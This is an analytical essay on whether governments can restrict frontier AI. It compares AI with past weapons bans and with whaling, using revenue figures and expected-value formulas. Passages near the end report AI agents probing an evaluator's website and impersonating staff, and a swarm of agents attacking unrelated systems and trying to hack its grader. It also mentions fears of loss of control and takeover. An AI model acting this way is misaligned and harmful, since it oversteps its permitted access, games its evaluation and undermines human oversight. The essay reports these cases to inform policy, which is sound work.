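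Lithuania is not known to have owned cluster munitions, so it gave up almost nothing by joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A ban on something its members don't want can attract many signatures, but those signatures are little guide to what members will do when they do want it. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has nevertheless damaged the reputations of countries that use cluster munitions. That damage did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using them, or Lithuania from leaving the convention.

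Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specialises in the law of war, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that limits on weapons already established in arsenals, such as mines, remain vulnerable to reversal. Nunn argues that early and narrow bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, can instead redirect a weapon's development. Mines fit this argument, but no government has yet argued publicly that it needs lasers to blind enemy soldiers, so we don't know whether the laser ban would hold if one did.

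### Chemical weapons

The prohibition on chemical weapons has lasted longer and goes further. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war but let states keep stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and possessing them, and gave an international organisation, the OPCW, the power to inspect. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them. The United States destroyed the last of these declared stocks in July 2023.

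Gas had limited value against prepared troops long before the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting, and the wind can carry the gas back. Nerve gas was still useful enough in 1969 that Nixon kept it. By the early 1990s the Cold War had ended, and precise conventional weapons could do much of what armies had wanted gas for. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical weapons, even for retaliation, once the convention took effect. For the United States, then, the comprehensive ban came fairly soon after gas had lost value.

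Later uses have mostly been against people who could not protect themselves. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the convention weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Islamic State fighters used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of trying to kill a former spy in England with a nerve agent, which Russia denied.

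ACOUP's essays on military history attribute this pattern to how armies fight. A modern army that moves quickly and spreads out gets more from explosives than from gas, while a weaker army attacking badly equipped opponents in fixed positions may still find gas useful. On this view, armies gave up gas mainly because it had little value to them, and the ban failed where gas remained valuable. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, gives more credit to the convention, arguing that inspections and near-universal condemnation reinforced a taboo. But Trabucco also thinks efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

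The war in Ukraine helps separate these explanations, because trench warfare has brought back some of the conditions in which armies first used gas. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. Russia denied it. No large-scale use of nerve gas has been confirmed, though Russia once declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stock in the world. It finished destroying that stock under inspection in 2017.

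Because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russian commanders had no declared stock of nerve gas when trench warfare returned in Ukraine. They might not have used it anyway, since artillery and drones kill soldiers effectively and a nerve gas attack might have drawn NATO countries further into the war. The major powers probably agreed to give up gas because it had little military value, but the destruction of their stocks now makes it harder for them to change their minds.

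The chemical ban also gave other governments stronger grounds for complaint than the mine treaty did. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and Britain and France joined it in further strikes in 2018. All three justified the strikes partly by citing the ban on chemical weapons. No one has threatened Finland with strikes for buying mines. But the strikes on Syria came only after chemical attacks had taken place, and a government with nuclear weapons would have less reason to fear such a response.

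### If biological weapons became useful

American officials dismissed biological weapons in 1969 partly because commanders could not predict or control their effects. Some scientists worry that advances in biotechnology could remove part of that objection. A biological weapon would be worth more to a government that could predict the weapon's effects, protect its own population, or avoid blame for an attack. But the weapons would still be slow to take effect and largely redundant for a country with nuclear weapons. They might therefore regain their value for some purposes and some governments, but not for all.

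The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and this matters more as the value of the weapons rises. The expected loss from cheating can be written as

C = pD

where p is the chance that a rival cheats and D is the damage to the state if it does. In 1969 the American government thought D was small. If D is 1, even a 50 percent chance of cheating costs only 0.5. If new weapons raised D to 100, the same chance would cost 50, and inspections that cut it to 5 percent would save 45. States would therefore need inspections most after the weapons had become useful, when a government with a secret programme would have the strongest reason to refuse them.

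The treaty would still have some effect, because a government that wanted the weapons would have to either withdraw openly, with three months' notice, or hide its programme. Hidden weapons are harder to test and train with, and they cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about them. But secrecy would hardly hinder a government planning a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union hid a very large programme for years.

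The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so complaints are hard to resolve. Members can ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but any permanent member can veto the request. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. Few governments believed the accusation, but there were no inspectors to examine the laboratories and settle the matter. A government that wants an excuse for its own programme can therefore make use of a false accusation.

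### What holds when value returns

Inspections don't guarantee that restraint will last either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had strict inspections for its first thirteen years, and the missiles it banned were still valuable when it was signed. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Meanwhile, China, which was never a party, had built many such missiles. The treaty ended once both members saw a reason to want the missiles again.

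Restraint that rests only on low value is therefore unlikely to survive a large and lasting return of value, particularly if a government fears invasion. The members that left the mine treaty were those for which B had risen most. The ban delayed their rearmament by a few years and brought them some criticism, so E was real but modest. E will be larger where a ban has removed stocks that are difficult to replace, or where using the weapon risks a military response, as with nerve gas. Norway's decision also suggests that a government may keep a promise despite some military disadvantage if it believes that leaving would encourage others to use the weapon, though Norway needed mines less than Finland did.

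## Could frontier AI lose its economic or military value?

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has not yet lost its value, unlike anti-personnel mines, which lost theirs and regained it when Finland and its neighbours came to fear an invasion. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began trading as a $1.5 trillion company after the biggest public stock offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. If governments restrict a technology only once it is worth little, frontier AI would have to lose most of its value before they restricted it.

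### What frontier AI is worth in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both grew quickly but lost money in the third quarter of 2026. The revenue figures below come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic's loss comes from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

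| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | over $10.9 billion |
| Valuation in November | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

What customers pay gives a rough lower limit for the forgone benefit. A customer who pays a price p for a model presumably expects to do at least as well as with the best alternative. If V is what the model is worth to the customer, and S is what the alternative would be worth after its own costs, then V − p ≥ S, and so

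p ≤ V − S = B

At the third quarter's pace, customers were paying the two companies about $108 billion a year, so they expected what they bought to be worth at least that much to them. They would probably lose more than that under a ban on all frontier models, because they couldn't switch to rival models either.

This estimate has several weaknesses. Some of the money pays for older and cheaper models, and companies sometimes buy things that turn out to be useless. The loss to the whole country would also be smaller than the loss to customers, since a ban would free the chips, electricity and engineers that now serve those customers. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the quarter to earn $10 billion.

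Revenue also doesn't show whether AI has made its users more productive. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the group's index of AI capability. But a tool can raise output without being as good as an employee, as spreadsheets did. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so people evidently find uses for systems that fall short of that standard.

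Military value is harder to estimate because so much of it lies in the future. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the American government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic alone now takes in almost that much in a day. But demand seems stronger than that sum suggests. After Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, the dispute led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company thought the label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The Pentagon would have had little reason to fight over the terms if it didn't think the models were useful.

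### A substitute appears

Kerosene could replace whale oil in lamps because lamp fuel only has to produce light. Customers use a single AI model to write software, search documents and answer letters, so a rival product would have to do all of these well to make the model obsolete. In an invented example, a model is worth 40 to a company for programming and 60 for everything else. If the company can buy a specialised programming tool worth 38, the benefit it forgoes by giving up the model (B) falls only from 100 to 62.

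The best argument for this route is Fogel's finding that canals could have done much of the railroads' work. People with ordinary software did nearly all the work that customers now give to AI, and most of those people are still available. S may therefore be higher than the excitement about AI suggests. But this substitute is likely to get worse with time, because firms that rely on AI will stop hiring and training people for the work. Extra staff also cannot replace a model that does something people cannot do.

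Customers who give up a model usually move to another one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing before its share sale, links Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with others. Users disliked several versions of Claude, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. For any one company's model, then, S is close to V, and customers would lose little if a government banned only that model. They would lose more under a ban on all frontier AI, because it would remove the good substitutes as well.

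A new kind of AI would not make frontier AI obsolete, because "frontier" refers to the most capable AI, whatever its method. A system that outperformed today's language models would become the new frontier. However, a safer system that did the same work could replace frontier AI, as HFC-134a replaced CFCs in refrigerators.

### Prices collapse

A fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report the lowest cost Epoch AI found, at different dates, for reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. In the full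 study, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the costs of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell as fast.

The cost of matching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

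Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work by Epoch AI, in which prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study it cites, the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. The choice of estimate doesn't affect the argument much. Even at 5-fold a year, work that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years.

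One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that prices fall partly because investors are subsidising users. OpenAI's accounts suggest the subsidy is large, since its revenue would have had to roughly double to cover its costs. But a subsidy of that size could explain only one halving of the price. To explain a 13-fold fall every year, the subsidy would have to keep growing at an impossible rate.

Rivals also catch up quickly. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Anyone can download an open model, so a company that spends billions of dollars on a new capability may be able to charge a high price for only a few months. Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

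This would hurt developers' profits, but the technology could remain just as useful. Suppose a task is worth $50 to a customer and costs the developer $2 to perform. At a price of $40, the developer makes $38 and the customer gains $10. If competition pushes the price down to $3, the developer makes $1 and the customer gains $47. The total gain is $48 in both cases, and a ban on the technology would eliminate all of it unless there was a substitute.

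Developers who make $1 on a task, however, would have less reason to fight a ban than developers who make $38, just as DuPont had less reason to defend CFCs once it could sell something else. Customers would have more to lose than before, though each might lose too little to organise. American whalers lost their market for lamp oil to cheaper fuels, whereas falling prices seem to be expanding the market for AI. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in a quarter despite what the Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". A company that halved its price and still increased its revenue by half would be selling three times as much.

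Cheap models could still reduce what users lose under a narrower restriction. If a government limited only the newest models, users could switch to older ones that remained legal. With V = 100 for the newest model and S = 90 for a cheap one, they would give up only 10. This is probably the most realistic way for B to become small without AI becoming less useful.

But this works only if the gap between old and new models stays small. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Customers who need the hardest work done will pay for a model that can do it, even if last year's model is almost free.

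### Investment stops

Investors could also decide that frontier AI will never earn back what it costs. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its annualised revenue at the end of October was $81 billion, by its own calculation. Some of the contracts require it to pay for capacity it does not use, so it could not cut all of its costs if sales fell.

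OpenAI looks more exposed, because it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The lower figure added to talk of a bubble.

The main argument that frontier AI will keep its economic value is growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue for the first half of the year, and if it doubled again, the company could cover the average commitment through 2030 with money left for other costs. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable and notes that it had $131 billion on hand even before it sold shares to the public. He wrote this a few days before news of its third-quarter operating loss, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. The need to rent capacity at short notice shows that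 Anthropic has plenty of demand, but it may not be able to meet that demand at a profit.

A crash would not necessarily mean that AI had become less valuable to its users. Investors might stop funding AI because customers had found the models useless, in which case V would have fallen. Or they might stop because competition had driven prices close to cost, in which case V would be as high as ever and customers would be getting most of it. Share prices would fall in both cases, so a government that relied on them could easily misjudge V. Customers' use of the models would be better evidence.

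The whaling industry crashed in 1931, but the ships and whales remained, and the Norwegian fleet went back to work after a season at home. After an AI crash, creditors would own data centres and trained models. To earn something from these assets, they would probably keep selling access to the models, since running an existing model costs far less than developing the next one.

Development is more vulnerable because it depends on investors to fund rising computing bills. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. If investors refused to fund another increase like that, progress at the frontier could slow sharply even if no government had chosen restraint. A government that wanted a limit might then find the industry too weak to resist. But that weakness might not last long, because investors could return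 and states might pay for development themselves if they wanted the military benefits.

### Military advantage cancels out

A country might gain little from military AI if nuclear weapons already protect its rivals. Patell and Guest discuss the fear that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. To gain this advantage over a nuclear power, a country would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest think this would require demanding technical conditions, and they cite Coates, who concludes that such an advantage is unlikely. On this view, frontier AI resembles germ weapons in 1969 because it adds little to what a nuclear arsenal already does.

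AI could also lose its military value if rivals had equally good systems. Neither side would then have an advantage, and both would be paying for a stalemate. This does not necessarily mean that B would be close to zero or that both would be happy to stop.

The trouble is that each state compares having the systems with being the only one without them. Suppose that military AI costs each of two rivals k = 10 a year, and that a state without it would lose d = 100 if the other still had it. If both gave it up, each would save 10. If only one gave it up, it would save 10 and lose 100, so its own forgone benefit is 90, even though the two arsenals cancel out. If p is the chance that the other side secretly keeps its systems, a joint ban is worth

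k − pd = 10 − 100p

and each state should refuse it unless the chance of cheating is below 10 percent.

This helps explain why military stalemates have seldom led states to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. They limited some of their missiles and eliminated one class, but kept the rest. Patell and Guest note that the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war, a kind of restraint that leaves the weapons in place. Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States did not need them to answer Soviet ones. A state would be in the same position with AI only if it could deal with a rival's AI by other means.

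Parity in AI may also be hard to reach and harder to keep. Patell and Guest describe how a small lead could grow because AI helps to develop better AI. Hardware is currently uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, though this compares single sites rather than each country's total capacity. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Buyers would be unlikely to go to that trouble if they expected rivals' AI to cancel out the advantage soon.

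Governments may also act on mistaken fears. Patell and Guest argue that even if a decisive advantage is impossible, a rival that believed it was possible might attack before the United States obtained it. A rival might also fear the work of private companies, as when Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. In the decision rule, the risk of such a war would count as harm to avoid, H, so it would be a reason for restraint even if AI were valuable.

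Under the restraint that Patell and Guest have in mind, the United States could keep its AI but would have to convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Even that is difficult. A promise reassures a rival only if the penalty for breaking it would exceed what an aggressive government could gain, and the gain from overwhelming power might be larger than any penalty. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once they had the power.

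Unlike germ weapons, AI also has civilian customers. If generals decided that AI was useless to them, businesses would still want it, and so would governments that hoped to tax those businesses. AI would therefore lose only one part of V if it lost its military value.

### The systems prove unusable

The closest parallel to the military case against germ weapons, with their unpredictable effects, would be a discovery that AI systems are too unreliable to use. The value of an AI system depends partly on what happens when it goes wrong. If it does a task correctly with probability q, each success is worth v, each failure costs f and checking costs m, then on average the task is worth

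V = qv − (1 − q)f − m

A system that succeeds 95 percent of the time, with v = 100 and m = 10, is worth an average of 60 per task if a failure costs 500. If a failure costs 5,000, the system loses an average of 165 per task, and a sensible owner would switch it off. The same system can therefore be useful for drafting letters but do more harm than good when controlling a weapon, where a failure can cost far more.

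Some evidence suggests that failures are a serious problem. Epoch AI reported that during an outside evaluation in October 2026, AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of a test score excludes the cost of retries, checks and human approval, which probably falls much more slowly. If so, m may become most of the cost of using AI, however cheap the models get.

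Unreliability would probably rule out only some uses of AI, because f varies so much between tasks. Customers can start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and move on as the systems improve. Germ weapons had few such uses, since nobody could test them first in a war where failure mattered little. AI users get evidence about q every day, and they pay for more AI each quarter, which suggests that they find q acceptable for much of their work.

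A system can also be reliable almost all the time but fail disastrously on rare occasions. Its customers might see years of good results before the failure, and they would overvalue it throughout. A large accident could quickly change their estimates of f. This may be the most likely way for frontier AI to suddenly lose much of its value, although governments might respond by demanding better safeguards instead of abandoning the technology.

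Unlike unreliability, loss of control does not imply a low V, because an AI system that escaped human control might be extremely competent. The objection to it would be the harm it could do, H. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, though Mowshowitz thinks that this one still plays the danger down. Anthropic keeps selling the technology and investors bought the shares, so the warning has not made it worthless. If governments restricted frontier AI because they feared losing control of it, they would be giving up something valuable, as Britain did in 1807.

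The relationship between military buyers and developers has also reversed since 1969, when the Army's laboratory could invent germ weapons that the armed services did not want to buy. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted more access than the company would give it.

### A frontier that moves

All five routes look more plausible for a particular model than for frontier AI as a whole. "Frontier AI" refers to whichever models are most capable at the time, so when one falls behind, another takes its place. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Models without that step improved by 6 points a year. As long as the frontier keeps advancing, last year's model is an imperfect substitute for this year's.

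Developers depend on continually improving their models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reads the filing as saying Anthropic will not slow down alone. A developer whose current product will be cheap within a year is worth $1.5 trillion only if investors expect it to keep making better products.

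A fixed level of capability can lose most of its commercial value within months without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the computing costs $1 million when the model is new. If that cost fell at Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, it would be about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $460 after three. Test scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of an attack, which needs more than computing, and defenders would also be improving their software. But more people could afford the attempt as the capability became less profitable to sell.

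AI models are harder to get rid of than the technologies that governments gave up late. Whaling companies scrapped or sold ships they no longer needed, and the American army destroyed its germ weapons. An old AI model works as well as it did on the day of its release, and copying it costs almost nothing. Once people have downloaded an open model, no government can collect all the copies. If a government waited until a capability was worthless to its developers, they might easily agree to a ban, but the government might then find it almost impossible to enforce.

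The same problem affects any rule with a fixed threshold. A limit that covers only the best models when a government adopts it will cover cheap and common ones a few years later, unless officials keep raising it. If they raise it to match the frontier, it will always apply to the newest models, which have the poorest substitutes and offer the most benefit to give up.

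## Can limits on AI come before its value falls?

A government that waits for frontier AI to lose its value before restricting it will leave it unrestricted during the years when it is most powerful. With whaling, such a wait meant that whalers had already done most of their killing by the time of the 1982 vote, and the moratorium could protect only the whales that were left.

The comparison assumes that AI's dangers grow with its usefulness, and there is some reason to think so. The ability to work for hours without supervision, find flaws in software and cooperate with copies of itself makes a system valuable to a company, but would also make it hard to stop if it did something its owner didn't want. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated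 to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

If h₁ is the chance of a catastrophe in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second, and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe by year T is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

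Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's value rises and then falls over six years, and that the yearly risk rises and falls with it, at 1, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 percent. Without a ban, the total risk is about 13 percent. A government that bans AI at the start of the sixth year, when AI is no longer worth much, has already run a risk of about 12 percent, so the ban reduces the total by less than one percentage point.

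Waiting for a technology's value to fall before limiting it may work even less well for AI than it did for whaling. Whaling eventually became unprofitable because it depleted the whales. Harm done by an AI system doesn't make the system less profitable unless an accident frightens customers away, so AI's value might never fall far enough for a government to act.

### What early limits give up

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time. The models of 2023 could not carry out long plans or deceive people in any serious way, and Amodei compares studying them for signs of danger to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can do both, so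 researchers now have something to study, and Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A delay is worthwhile when

Δp × D > B

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, D is the damage a catastrophe would do, and B is the benefit that people forgo while they wait. If a delay costs 2 and a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. If researchers learn nothing during the delay, Δp is zero and the delay is a pure loss, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

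B could also be large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He sells AI, and his dates may be wrong, but if AI does speed up medicine, some people will die because of a delay.

However, governments could have used a pause in 2023 for more than research. They could have trained inspectors and negotiated with each other before AI companies were worth trillions of dollars and had so much to defend. Amodei's commercial position has also changed, as has his opinion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race that Amodei proposes to slow, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leader loses less than its rivals when everyone slows down together. This commercial interest doesn't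 make the argument about 2023 wrong, but it is a reason to want the same judgment from someone with less at stake.

An early limit may also target the wrong thing, because its drafters must describe a danger before they have seen much of it. The 1980 treaty on conventional weapons restricts weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that states have argued for decades about munitions that burn people but have some other main purpose. A rule about AI could fail in the same way if it named a type of system and developers achieved the same ability by other means.

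### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments might give up very little by limiting a few uses of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They didn't sign a treaty, define control or offer to let each other check compliance.

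Neither leader gave up much. Handing the launch decision to a machine might save a few minutes, but missile submarines can retaliate even after their country has been hit, so a country that has them doesn't need to respond that quickly. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. The expected loss from cheating, C, was also small. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the main danger would be an accident, which an automated American system would not prevent. Both countries would avoid some risk of accidental war, which is H in the decision rule.

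Automation could become more useful if warning times shrank. In 2019 the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need an automated response system because an enemy could soon strike before a president had time to decide. The 2024 statement also covers only the final decision. Software can still interpret the radar data, and a president with six minutes to respond to a screen showing incoming missiles may have only formal control over the decision.

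Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's account, as quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, was only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is open to many interpretations.

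Both sides put the promise about nuclear launches in writing, but leaders had no wish to delegate those launches anyway. The promise about all military decisions would have affected systems that armies are now buying, and it did not appear in both sides' written statements. We would expect this from the decision rule, but two summits are weak evidence, and Trump's government may simply care less about written statements than Biden's did.

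Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may stop an accident from becoming a war, and it requires no restraint, since neither side has to give up a weapon to use it.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator are much more useful to armies than automated nuclear launch systems. An enemy can disable a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that finds its own target can carry on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with AI or unmanned features. More than half, from seven countries, were in use by 2024, including Russia's Lancet, a drone that reportedly finds its own targets and crashes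 into them. Some of the other systems only help commanders plan.

On 21 November 2026, the members of the treaty on conventional weapons, which also bans blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant states as those that have the technology. All 128 members have to agree, so any of these three could have blocked a stronger text. Negotiators had to cancel some formal meetings after Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and they spent hours of the last night arguing over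 a few words.

So far the decision requires no state to give up anything. It may slightly increase P, the political gain from restraint, because a country that leaves talks it agreed to will look worse than one that never joined.

Crootof predicted in 2015 that states would resist a ban. She combined her list of conditions that favour weapons bans with Watts's, which gave twelve in all, and found that only one of them helped the campaign against autonomous weapons, namely that the public and civil society cared about it. The remaining conditions were irrelevant, inconclusive or pointed towards failure:

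- The weapons are uniquely effective where a person could not survive or could not react fast enough, so there is no good substitute.
- They are new, so there are no earlier rules to extend, and they could disrupt the way armies fight.
- Several armed forces already use them.
- They need not cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, because autonomy is a way of delivering a weapon and the warhead can be an ordinary one.
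- States disagree about what counts as autonomous, and an inspector can't easily tell whether a weapon chose its own target.

Most states faced no equivalent problems with the laser ban. Crootof concluded that autonomous weapons are more like submarines and crossbows, which governments failed to ban. Events since 2015 have mostly strengthened her case, because more armies now depend on the technology.

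But the weapons may be less valuable than governments think. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that armies may not find such failures until they are at war. Policymakers who can't tell how well the weapons work may overestimate them, because buying too few seems riskier than buying too many. Governments decide according to the value they expect, so realistic tests could make restraint easier if they revealed serious failures, though they could also show that the weapons work well.

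Human Rights Watch, whose report Crootof was answering, accepted that autonomous weapons could revolutionise warfare and argued that this made an early ban more urgent. Its argument is about the harm a ban would prevent (H), while Crootof's is about what states would lose (B and C). Both arguments could be right, in which case a ban would be badly needed but unlikely.

Nunn gives a more practical reason to act early. Soldiers can map and clear a minefield after a war, but a method of choosing targets by algorithm spreads through software, training and purchasing contracts, and nobody can remove it. To make an early rule easier for armies to accept, she would ban only systems that attack people without meaningful human control and regulate the rest. This follows the laser protocol, which let armies keep their range-finders. An army could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, missiles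 and other drones, so it would give up much less than under a complete ban. Inspectors would still struggle to tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one, because the two might differ only in their software.

Nunn also suggests that supporters may have to leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as they did for landmines. They could then agree on a strict text quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel would presumably stay out, and most members would be states with little to give up. Crootof wants states to agree on a general convention and add protocols on separate problems, such as who is accountable when a weapon kills the wrong people. She notes that states never banned nuclear weapons but did accept rules about them.

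### Safer substitutes

A government could also try to reduce what users would lose from limits on AI by giving them safer alternatives. The simplest alternatives are narrow systems, which do one kind of task. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't attack a computer network. Other narrow systems forecast the weather, read medical scans or translate text.

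For some scientific tasks, a narrow system may be worth as much as a frontier model or more. But customers pay frontier companies mainly for general work, much of it programming and office tasks, and this work changes from hour to hour. Narrow systems could therefore replace most of frontier AI's value in some scientific fields but only a small part elsewhere. A narrow system might also be dangerous itself if its task were designing viruses.

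The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general substitute in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities to show its uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please its users. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero started with about $30 million, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing every seven hours.

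The share of frontier AI's value that a Scientist AI could replace depends on how much of that value comes from answers rather than actions. Suppose a task is worth $50 and an AI agent can do it for $2, a gain of $48. A Scientist AI can explain how to do the task for the same $2, but a person then has to spend $40 worth of time doing it, so the gain is only $8. If the customer only wants an answer, the two systems are equally good. Across 100 such tasks, 40 that need only an answer and 60 that need action, the agent produces a gain of $4,800 and the Scientist AI produces $2,400, half as much.

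These figures are invented, and the real share is uncertain. A Scientist AI could probably keep much of the value of research assistance, forecasting and medical advice, including some of the cures that Amodei hopes for, although people would have to run the experiments. It would keep little of the value of agents that write and test software overnight. It might be worth almost nothing compared with an agent in cyber defence, where a person may be too slow to act on its advice.

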